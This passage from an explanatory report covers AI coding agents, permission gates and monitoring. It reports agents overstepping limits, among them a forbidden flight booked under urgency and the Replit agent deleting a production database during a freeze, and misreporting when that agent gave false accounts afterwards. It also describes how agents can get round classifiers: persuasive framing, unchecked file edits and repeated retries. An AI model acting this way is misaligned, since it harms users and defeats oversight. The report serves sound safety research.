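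*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found related errors in software operations. It gave coding agents harmless but incomplete instructions in 69 families of tasks, each based on a documented incident, vulnerability or tool behaviour. Agents built on different models acted on the wrong target or went beyond what the user intended.

A question also has to come at the right time. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing information themselves at fixed points in an agent's work, so that the results didn't depend on whether it asked. The study covered 84 incomplete tasks and more than 6,000 runs. On one set of tool-use tasks, they measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. Agents that never learned the goal scored 0.40. Those that learned it 10% of the way through scored 0.78, close to the 0.80 for agents with full instructions.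 The score fell to 0.50 when they learned it 30% of the way through and to 0.39 at 70%, which was no better than never learning it.

Other information stayed useful for longer. On code-repair tasks, learning the constraints 90% of the way through still gave an average of 0.68, compared with 0.56 without them. Some of these averages come from only a few tasks, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

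In a separate test of 300 sessions, the agents could ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through, too late to help much with an unclear goal. All three are older models. The timing result suggests that an agent with an urgent task should ask before its first action, when the answer helps most and there is nothing to undo.

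Asking more questions is not always better. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a benchmark in which a person knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. A solver computes how much each fact matters to the plan, which shows whether it was worth asking about.

### Agents under pressure

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents strict rules and goals that were hard or impossible to reach while following them. They adapted three existing benchmarks and added a medical scenario. Under high pressure, the share of applicable rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while its success at reaching the goal rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Gemini 2.5 Pro's adherence fell from 0.692 to 0.468, and its success also fell.

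In one case, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9:00 without flying. After repeated searches, it found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. It cited the urgency and decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the request had the same obstacle but no urgent wording, the agent explained that no permitted route was available and stopped.

That pair of runs suggests that urgency has an effect, but the main figures don't isolate it. The high-pressure tasks combined urgency with rules that blocked the goal, so agents might have broken as many rules without the urgency. Jiang and Tang also tried keeping signals of urgency and failure away from the part of the agent that plans. This reduced Gemini's drop in adherence from 22.4 to 12.5 points, but GPT-4o's only from 16.6 to 14.6. In a preliminary test, a verifier that checked plans before execution improved results by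 just 3.2%.

Pressure can make a model more cautious. *GAIN* (2026) compared people and models in scenarios where following a rule conflicted with a goal. People followed the rule in 71.8% of cases without added pressure, but in only 42.0% to 52.0% under various pressures. GPT-5 referred the decision to someone else more often under pressure, in 54.0% to 72.0% of cases, up from 31.3%. The pressures included authority and personal gain, so this isn't a direct test of urgency.

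*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) comes closest to testing tone alone. Agents negotiated against a time limit, and some received a reminder at each turn that the matter was urgent but no information about the time left. These agents reached agreement more often than agents that received a countdown. The reminder was useful because the deadline was real, but the result also implies that a sender can change an agent's behaviour with urgent wording that contains no facts.

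### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software platform Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, and later wrote that it had "panicked". Lemkin had spent nine days building an app with the agent. According to SaaStr, he had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. The agent's instruction file, which it later quoted, contained the words "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

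The agent then ran `npm run db:push`, a command for updating a database's structure, without asking. SaaStr's app used a single database for both development and live data, and that database lost records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by NDTV that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore an earlier version, but he tried and recovered the data.

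80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's explanation that it panicked when the database appeared empty and ran the command, believing it was safe because another tool had reported no changes. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent also wrote that it "panicked instead of thinking".

This apparent confession of haste is weak evidence of the cause, because the agent wrote it afterwards, in answer to an angry user who asked whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". Lemkin had also made the agent write an apology for earlier mistakes the day before, so its context already contained an example to follow. Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* warns against forcing such admissions.

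Language models readily apologise for things that never happened. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots apologise because they echo what people say. In an example from AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, ChatGPT apologised in a new conversation for its advice about hiring a giraffe, although it had never given any.

The agent's statements in this case were also unreliable. It was wrong about restoring the data, and it claimed to have destroyed "months of work" on a project that was nine days old. Its explanation that it "panicked" is inconsistent and can't establish the order of events. If the database already looked empty before the command ran, either an earlier event had cleared it or the agent had misread it. Logs of the commands and the database's state could show which happened. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he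 now knew, he would have challenged the agent's report.

This request wasn't urgent either, since nobody needed a database change that day. The freeze also made it plain that the agent lacked authority, so the simple rule would have strongly favoured asking. Only the state of the database was unclear. SaaStr says Replit's design at the time made a real freeze impossible to enforce, so the instruction worked only if the model complied. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

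### Real emergencies and invented ones

Refusing can also do harm. *The Hardest Thing to Teach an Autonomous Agent* describes a Cruise robotaxi that correctly stopped for an emergency vehicle, then stayed where it was and blocked an ambulance. Standing still was the cautious option, but the harm it caused grew with every minute.

Suppose an intruder is copying the shop's customer records, and the agent is 70% sure which of two servers the intruder is using. Shutting down the wrong one would cost $50,000, and waiting ten minutes for an engineer would cost $20,000. The expected loss from acting is $15,000, so under the rule the agent should act. But if the true chance of being right is only 50%, the expected loss is $25,000 and the agent should wait. In an emergency, the decision can depend on an estimate that nobody has time to check.

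The rule also covers only two options, guessing and waiting. A reversible holding action will often be better than either. For example, blocking outgoing traffic from both servers for ten minutes might cost $3,000 and stop the theft while the engineer answers. The agent still needs permission to do this, even in an emergency. An organisation that wants agents to act in emergencies should decide beforehand which actions they may take, or an agent may make its own exception, as with the flight to Tokyo.

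Suppose an agent receives a message in a director's name, demanding a $50,000 payment within the hour and claiming that a $2 million deal will otherwise collapse. Even if the agent thinks there is only a 10% chance that the message is genuine, the expected loss from paying is $45,000, far below the claimed cost of delay. An agent that accepted the message's figure for that cost would pay. Any sender could therefore defeat the rule by inventing a large enough loss.

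The agent should therefore consider harm from delay only if it can confirm it from a source the sender doesn't control, such as a signed contract or the courier's own schedule. Calling the director on a known number would take minutes and would also show whether the request is genuine. The drawback is that an honest sender with an undocumented emergency also has to wait.

### What researchers have tested

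Huang and colleagues and Gulati and colleagues varied how much agents knew about a task but did not vary its urgency. Jiang and Tang raised the pressure but stated the rules clearly, so their agents knew what they were not allowed to do. The entity-binding gate's results cover unclear targets, but again without varying urgency. None of these experiments shows whether urgency makes an agent less likely to ask about an unclear request.

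Much of the advice for that situation comes from practitioners. *The Hardest Thing to Teach an Autonomous Agent* proposes an action gate that evaluates risk and scope, a warning when several planners disagree, and built-in conditions for halting. It reports no tests of them. The studies above don't test independent confirmation of a claimed deadline either.

A suitable experiment would give agents the same task in four versions that vary urgency and clarity separately, as the shop's messages do. It would have to count wrong actions and unnecessary questions, and measure the harm done by waiting.

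## Whether the check should read the agent's own reasoning

An agent that guesses which Hartley order to cancel may write, just before the call, that it is guessing. The call contains only an order number, so it looks the same whether the agent guessed or made sure. A check that reads the agent's reasoning could therefore stop some actions that a check on calls alone would allow.

Most current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that developers can monitor this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, though they warn that the method is imperfect and may be fragile. The case for letting an action gate read the text rests on four premises:

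1. The written reasoning reflects what drives the action.
2. Flaws in the reasoning predict bad actions.
3. A checker can recognise those flaws.
4. Reading the reasoning does not bias the checker.

### Does the text reflect what drives the action?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to observe directly, so they look for inconsistent behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists signs that can include arguing for the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, changing an answer because of a hint in the prompt, and writing steps that contradict the conclusion. The paper finds that models trained to reason at length before answering are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

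Another method is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after someone inserts a mistake into a step, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how much an outside reader can learn from the written reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still leave out a factor that mattered. Such omissions are a particular problem for a gate that looks for malformed reasoning. The most common fault in Lin and colleagues' single-action tests was acting before the evidence was complete, and an agent that doesn't realize it needs to check something has no reason to mention it.

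In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* both reported evidence that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Developers may be able to counter this with more training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. Monitorability improved in all three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. However, an organisation that only rents a model can't retrain it, so it has to work with the reasoning the model already produces.

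### Do flaws in the text predict bad actions, and can a checker find them?

The best evidence for reading the reasoning comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which reports that monitoring it for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and scored it as follows:

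score = share of misbehaviour caught × share of harmless cases left alone

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.81. The score is useful for comparing monitors, but a gate has to meet a stricter standard. Out of 10,000 legitimate calls, the monitor that scores 0.81 would wrongly stop 1,000 if it were used as a gate.

Misbehaviour also differs from malformed reasoning. A log of calls and results already shows many defects, such as the agent's failure to open a charge record. The agent's explanation adds most when the log doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound, as with the guess about the Hartley order. Even then, a log in which the agent finds two matching orders and asks no question strongly suggests that it guessed.

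A model can have good grounds for an action but explain them badly, so a gate that refused every action with a contradictory explanation would also refuse some well-supported ones.

### Does reading the text bias the checker?

An explanation that helps a checker understand an action may also persuade it to approve, even if the agent isn't hostile. An agent that has wrongly concluded that a computing job belongs to the user, for example, will probably say so confidently in its explanation. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to bad behavior.

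Anthropic considered this problem when it built auto mode, which lets its coding agent Claude Code work without asking the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that a classifier, itself a language model, approves or blocks actions for the user. The classifier did worse on a test set of bad actions when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to its input. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and makes the agent's framing less likely to influence the verdict.

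This is direct but limited evidence against the fourth premise. Anthropic gives no figures for the comparison and reports the effect of messages and tool results together, so the harm done by the explanations alone is unknown.

### How auto mode works

Auto mode sorts every action into one of three tiers:

- **Tier 1** covers tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, and specific actions that the user has allowed in advance. They run without a check. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because the most damaging commands would otherwise skip the classifier.
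- **Tier 2** covers edits to files inside the project folder. They also run without a check, on the grounds that the user can review them later through version control.
- **Tier 3** covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and external tools. These actions go to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because an attacker's instructions would enter through them. Anthropic tried removing the user's messages too. That version missed the fewest bad actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

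The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage takes the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

| | False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | Missed blocks, 52 real overeager actions | Missed blocks, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
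|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks but lets more bad actions through. The false-block rate of 0.4% means about 40 of the 10,000 calls were wrongly blocked, which few users would mind. The 17% miss rate is much less certain. It is based on about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed.

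In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent would try to overwrite the branch's history, which the user had not mentioned. Reading the agent's explanation would probably not have prevented the classifier's mistake, since an overeager agent is likely to believe it has permission.

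Leaving out the tool results has a clearer drawback. Anthropic acknowledges that if a user never named a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up. In the refund example, such a classifier would receive the complaint about order 4417 and the request to refund charge B, but not the record that places charge B under order 4471, so it couldn't detect that the evidence is about the wrong object. The missing record, however, is a tool result, not the agent's explanation.

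Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts about the agent's surroundings, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The classifier now receives the code repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether code is about to go to a public, private or trusted destination. Anthropic made such changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. The miss rate on these attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the revised classifier caught about half of those previously missed and missed about 2% of those previously caught. The added facts come from the repository, so the agent's account of them can't mislead the classifier.

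### An independent test with 128 requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or code branches. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many objects they could refer to and how much damage a mistake could do. One request was "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", and the system contained another job for the same ticket that the agent had to leave alone. An answer key lists which objects the agent may change.

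The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected something outside the permitted set. Auto mode allowed 115 of these, or 81.0%.

| Actions | Number | Forbidden actions blocked | Forbidden actions allowed | Missed blocks | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 160 | 27 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits never shown to the classifier | 93 | 0 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
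| All | 253 | 27 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 64 misses in the first row are wrong verdicts. The classifier never checked the other 51, because auto mode allows edits in the project folder without consulting it. In this test, the project folder contained files that recorded the state of jobs and stored data, and the agent sometimes edited those files when it could not find the usual command. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was not trying to evade the check. Anthropic exempts edits because people can review them later, but that is much less reassuring when a file controls a running system.

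Closing the gap alone would have lowered the overall miss rate only from 81% to about 70%, if the classifier had judged the 51 edits no better than it judged the other forbidden actions.

Ji and colleagues point out that the 81% also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic collected accidents from its employees' ordinary work, whereas this benchmark deliberately places permitted and forbidden objects next to each other and makes many requests vague. The mix of tasks within the benchmark affects the 81% too. Deleting stored files accounted for 84 of the 142 forbidden actions, and auto mode missed 78 of them. Without those tasks, the miss rate would have been 64%. An organisation would have to know how often its own requests are this unclear before it could learn much from either figure.

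The classifier seems to respond more to danger than to permission. For low-risk systems, auto mode missed 88.1% of forbidden actions and wrongly blocked 9.2% of permitted ones. For high-risk systems, it missed 74.7% but wrongly blocked 34.8%. Over whole tasks, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, and the agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks with auto mode, compared with 29.7% with no permission check.

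### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, which by default lets it read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands without network access. When it needs to do something else, it asks for approval. With Auto-review switched on, that request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

The reviewer described in OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, does not see the agent's hidden reasoning ("Hidden assistant reasoning is not included"). It does receive the updates that the agent has shown to the user, whereas auto mode removes such updates.

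| Input | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls | Yes | Yes, where relevant |
| Tool results | No | Yes, where relevant |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

The reviewer can also look up missing context with read-only checks, though OpenAI says it seldom does. OpenAI designed the reviewer to block actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, broadly weakening security, and causing damage that might be irreversible. It may approve a risky action the user explicitly requested.

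*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports OpenAI's own results. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions at the company, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. In the formal evaluation, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. This figure shows how rarely the reviewer blocks requests, but not how often its decisions are correct.

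Trębacz and colleagues measured the reviewer's recall, the share of bad actions it blocked. Recall was 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions, so the reviewer missed 9.7%. Comparing this with auto mode's 17% doesn't show which system is better, because OpenAI constructed its cases and Anthropic collected its cases from real sessions. Recall on three types of prompt injection was 99.3%, but it dropped to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

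Both companies still consider the agent's reasoning useful outside the gate. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, and they recommend additional monitoring, including of the chain of thought. Anthropic calls the two methods complementary. A gate can stop a harmful action even if the reasoning behind it looks innocent, and a monitor that reads the reasoning can detect a harmful purpose when the action looks harmless.

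### What the checkers were missing

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with a third coding agent, Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%). Each checker judged only its own agent's actions, so these rates don't rank the products either. None of the three checkers blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

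Yang and colleagues then looked for the evidence a checker would have needed. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool result. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. A checker could not reliably have found this rule in the agent's reasoning, because nobody had told the agent about it.

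It is therefore debatable whether approving such a deletion is a mistake. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent decides for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so by that standard the classifier should have blocked the deletion. But the same standard would also have blocked many deletions of the user's own files, since the request was equally vague about those.

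To test the explanation, Yang and colleagues added a statement of scope to each request, such as a limit to one person's files in one part of the system. They then resubmitted the same recorded actions:

| Checker | Missed blocks: original request / with scope | False blocks: original request / with scope |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% / 8% | 42% / 2% |
| Codex | 92% / 20–26% | 10% / 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% / 20% | 29% / 2% |

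The change for Claude Code is far larger than chance would produce, but the exact rates are uncertain because the checker's results varied between runs. In three rounds with the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

Using a stronger model instead did not have the same effect. With the original requests, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. As a result, false blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

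Yang and colleagues also found that tool results helped only when the models had a statement of scope. They gave nine models the same checking procedure and varied the input. Without a statement of scope, the models missed 58% of forbidden actions, and 62% when they also received tool results. With a statement of scope, they missed 9%, and 2% when they also received tool results. A job cancellation command contains only an identifier, so even a checker given the rule needs tool results to identify the job's owner. With the rule but no tool results, the models missed 60% of forbidden cancellations, compared with 4% when they had both.

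This fits Lin and colleagues' Evidence Ledger, which also needs a list of requirements and evidence for each. It complicates Anthropic's finding that tool results made auto mode's classifier worse. Part of the reason may be that the classifier had no precise rule to compare them with, though neither study tested this directly.

### Evidence that the agent does not write

These results favour a position between reading everything and reading only the calls. The check ignores the agent's free-form explanation but requires plans and evidence that it can verify independently. Soteria uses formal plans for this, and evidence-carrying agents use certificates. If an agent stated that charge B was a duplicate, the check would not accept the statement until it had verified it against the charge's record.

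For shell commands, the relevant evidence may be what the command does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so in one project it removes only the old build files and in another it removes the source code. The agent's explanation would probably be the same in both.

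The Caper system takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there and records the effects, such as changed files and attempts to use the network. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and restores the snapshot if it doesn't. On 682 tasks with a risk of harm, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems, including auto mode. On a second set, in which an ordinary-looking command ran a harmful tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with the other systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

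Wu and colleagues also tried giving the reviewer predicted effects. Predictions reduced harm but not false blocks, while observed effects reduced both. This comparison supports using independent evidence fairly directly. However, Caper's reviewer also receives the session history, so the study doesn't show what happens when a check ignores explanations. The method is also limited to effects that software can undo. For example, a shop can't test a refund this way, because restoring a snapshot wouldn't take the money back out of the customer's bank account.

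The middle position requires someone to write the rules, a drawback that the results above understate. Yang and colleagues derived their statements of scope from the answer key, so the statements were complete and correct. They did not test partial or mistaken ones, which most organisations would produce at first. A clear rule may also provide much of its benefit before the check, by changing what the agent proposes. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

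A checker must also treat the rule as binding. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low rating for authorization. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. It had the right rule and detected the violations in those 16 cases, but allowed the actions anyway, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. An ordinary program that compared the job's owner with the permitted owner would not have made those exceptions.

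A check that ignored explanations altogether would miss the occasional admission, such as an agent's remark that it is guessing between two Hartleys. An organisation could catch these admissions by sending the reasoning to a separate monitor that can add a block but never remove one. A persuasive explanation might then keep the monitor from adding a block, but it could not undo one made by the check. The monitor would also cause more false blocks, and none of these studies measures how many.

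## What should happen after an action is refused

A gate that refuses a tool call leaves the task unfinished. The software's next step determines how much harm a mistaken refusal does and whether a correct refusal continues to block the action.

### Five responses to one refusal

Suppose a gate blocks the refund of charge B because the charge belongs to order 4471 and the complaint is about order 4417. The software can respond in five ways, and it can combine them.

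A system that refuses an action can return a reason to the agent. The reason has to be specific enough for the agent to know what to look up, such as "The order numbers don't match" rather than "denied by policy". It also shouldn't leak sensitive information. Caper, which tries out shell commands in a snapshot, names the harmful effect without quoting secret values. Because a reason can also help an agent find a way around the block, Claude Code and Codex both add an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route.

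After refusing an action, a system can let the agent revise it. This requires a legitimate alternative, a starting state that the refused action hasn't changed, and a fresh check of the new attempt. Soteria's worklist helps the agent find an alternative. JevAct doesn't meet the last requirement because it executes a third proposal unchecked. In one test by Wu and colleagues, a user asked an agent to deploy a project with a supplied tool, which also overwrote a source file. Caper blocked the command and restored the snapshot, and the agent then copied the files to the right folder itself.

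The agent can ask the user, if the user is available and has information the gate lacks, such as which order a customer meant. When a user overrides a refusal, the approval should cover only the blocked action. OpenAI says that a Codex user can approve one retry of a refused action, and that the reviewer checks the retry and may still refuse it.

After refusing an action, the software can pass the decision to a reviewer, such as a shop manager. This is necessary when the user isn't entitled to decide. For example, a customer can't approve her own refund. The reviewer needs authority, the evidence and enough time, and the software needs a default in case nobody replies.

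Finally, it can end the run, which requires a safe place to stop and a record of what the agent has already done. Here, stopping is safe because no money has moved.

These responses appeared together in OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, in which the reviewer refused seven of 720 requests. After four of the refusals the agent continued by a safer route, and after three it stopped and asked the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that, across OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. They don't say how many of the seven refusals were correct, and if a refusal was mistaken, the new route added work without making the action safer.

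### Limits on repeated attempts

An agent that may revise its action can also keep trying until something gets through. Both products therefore limit refusals:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Refusals overall | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| At the limit | Auto mode pauses and the user decides on actions individually | Codex aborts the current turn |

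The limits matter because each retry gives a harmful action another chance to pass the check. If a check misses 17% of harmful actions and each attempt is independent, an agent will get at least one through roughly 43% of the time with three attempts (1 − 0.83³) and 98% of the time with 20. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true chances are probably lower. The overall limit is necessary because in Codex a single approved request resets the count of consecutive refusals, so an agent could keep resetting it by alternating harmful and harmless requests.

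The limit has less effect in unattended runs. Claude Code originally ended an unattended run when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now blocks the action and lets the agent keep working, unless the operator has set up another way to answer prompts. This avoids abandoning a long job over a few mistaken blocks, but it gives a persistent agent more attempts.

### A transfer stopped halfway

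Ending a run can do more harm than the action it prevents. Suppose a customer's rent is due, and she asks an agent to move $500 from her savings account at one bank to her checking account at another to cover it. The agent withdraws the money into a holding account, but the gate blocks the deposit because the account number doesn't match the one on file. If the run ends there, the money stays in the holding account and the rent payment fails, even though the gate was right to block the deposit.

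Within a single database, software can group both steps into a transaction and roll it back, which restores the earlier state. Two banks have no shared database to roll back, so the agent needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as paying the $500 back into savings.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, stress that compensation doesn't erase what happened. Deleting a record, for example, can't retract a message that someone has already received. Compensation also needs permission and can fail. Repaying a transfer is another tool call, so a gate that blocks all further transfers after a problem would block the repayment too.

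In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) built a recovery system that logs every tool call and pairs tools with their opposites, such as booking and cancelling a flight. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car, RAC first retries and then looks for an alternative. If both fail, it cancels the completed bookings in reverse order, because later steps can depend on earlier ones. On complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in time and model usage than methods that leave recovery to a language model.

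If RAC finds no compensating tool, it assumes that the original call had no side effects. This rule is risky because the assumption is false for some actions, such as sending an email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a safer approach. The operator classifies actions in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and non-compensable actions need explicit authorization.

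Recovery is harder after a timeout, when the agent doesn't know whether a step happened. A balance that shows no withdrawal doesn't prove that the withdrawal failed, because the bank may still be processing the request. Repeating the request is safe if it carries the same unique key as the original and the bank ignores duplicates, but only until the key expires.

Zhu and colleagues tested two models on 58 simulated recoveries of this kind. The models reached a verifiably safe completion in 9 cases with the available evidence alone, and in 30 when a planner also recommended each next step. The other 28 cases still didn't reach one, even though the planner had a complete list of what might have happened, which a real operator would rarely have. Avoiding the half-finished state is easier. A check of the whole plan could have compared the account numbers before the withdrawal, whereas a gate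 that examines only the current call detects the problem only after the withdrawal.

### When the check itself fails

If the check crashes, the software must choose without a verdict. Let *q* be the chance that the next action is harmful, *H* the harm if it runs, and *D* the cost of refusing a legitimate action. The expected losses are

fail-open: qH  fail-closed: (1 − q)D

Take two actions by the shop's agent, with invented costs and q = 1%:

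| Action | H | D | Expected loss if fail-open | Expected loss if fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag an order for follow-up (reversible) | $5 | $1 | $0.05 | $0.99 |
| Permanently delete a customer's account (irreversible) | $10,000 | $1 | $100.00 | $0.99 |

The shop should let the agent tag orders during an outage but not delete accounts, so it needs a separate setting for each tool rather than one for the whole gate. The value of q may also change during the outage, because an attacker who can crash the check will do so just before a harmful action. Fail-open is therefore suitable only where even an attacker could do little damage. Reversibility doesn't settle every case, because refusing the second half of the bank transfer itself does harm, which makes D much larger.

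Claude Code's auto mode fails closed, meaning that it denies an action when its server returns no verdict. It can also stop the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row. The web-service hooks in the same product fail open by default. Codex reports a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The distinction is useful because a refusal should change the agent's plan, while an outage should only delay it.

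A working check can also lack the evidence to decide. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that reports "unknown" separately from "violation", and a gate that blocks both. The gate reduced the share of successful attacks from 43% to 5% for one agent and from 48% to 6% for another. The agents still completed 83% and 88% of harmless tasks, about three percentage points fewer than without the gate, but completion fell to 77% when the monitor received incomplete records.

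### How many blocks are correct

Even a check with a low error rate can be wrong most of the times it blocks something. As an illustration, suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and the check has auto mode's error rates of 0.4% false blocks and 17% missed blocks, which means 83% detection. Among 10,000 actions, it would block about 40 of the 9,999 harmless ones and, on average, 0.83 of the one harmful action. The share of correct blocks is

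0.83 / (0.83 + 40) ≈ 2%

Checking only risky actions may improve this. Suppose 720 of the 10,000 actions go to the check, as in OpenAI's sample, and the harmful one is among them:

| Illustration | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions blocked | Correct share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 10,000 | 40 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Check 720, with 0.4% false blocks | 2.9 | 0.83 | 22% |
| Check 720, but the same 40 false blocks occur | 40 | 0.83 | 2% |
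| Check all 10,000 during an attack, with 100 harmful | 40 | 83 | 68% |

The third row could happen in practice. A check is most likely to block harmless actions by mistake when they look risky, so leaving out the obviously safe ones may remove few false blocks. Narrowing the check also fails if the harmful action is outside the selected group, as with the 51 forbidden file edits that auto mode never examined in the test by Ji and colleagues.

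A check can be tolerable even if only 2% of its blocks stop a harmful action, as long as each false block causes little disruption. Anthropic argues that a false block in auto mode usually leads to a single retry, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way. If each block interrupted a person instead, the same check would produce about 41 interruptions per 10,000 actions, at most one of them over a harmful action. Someone who approved all 41 without reading them would be right 98% of the time but would let any harmful action through.

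### People and a classifier on the same commands

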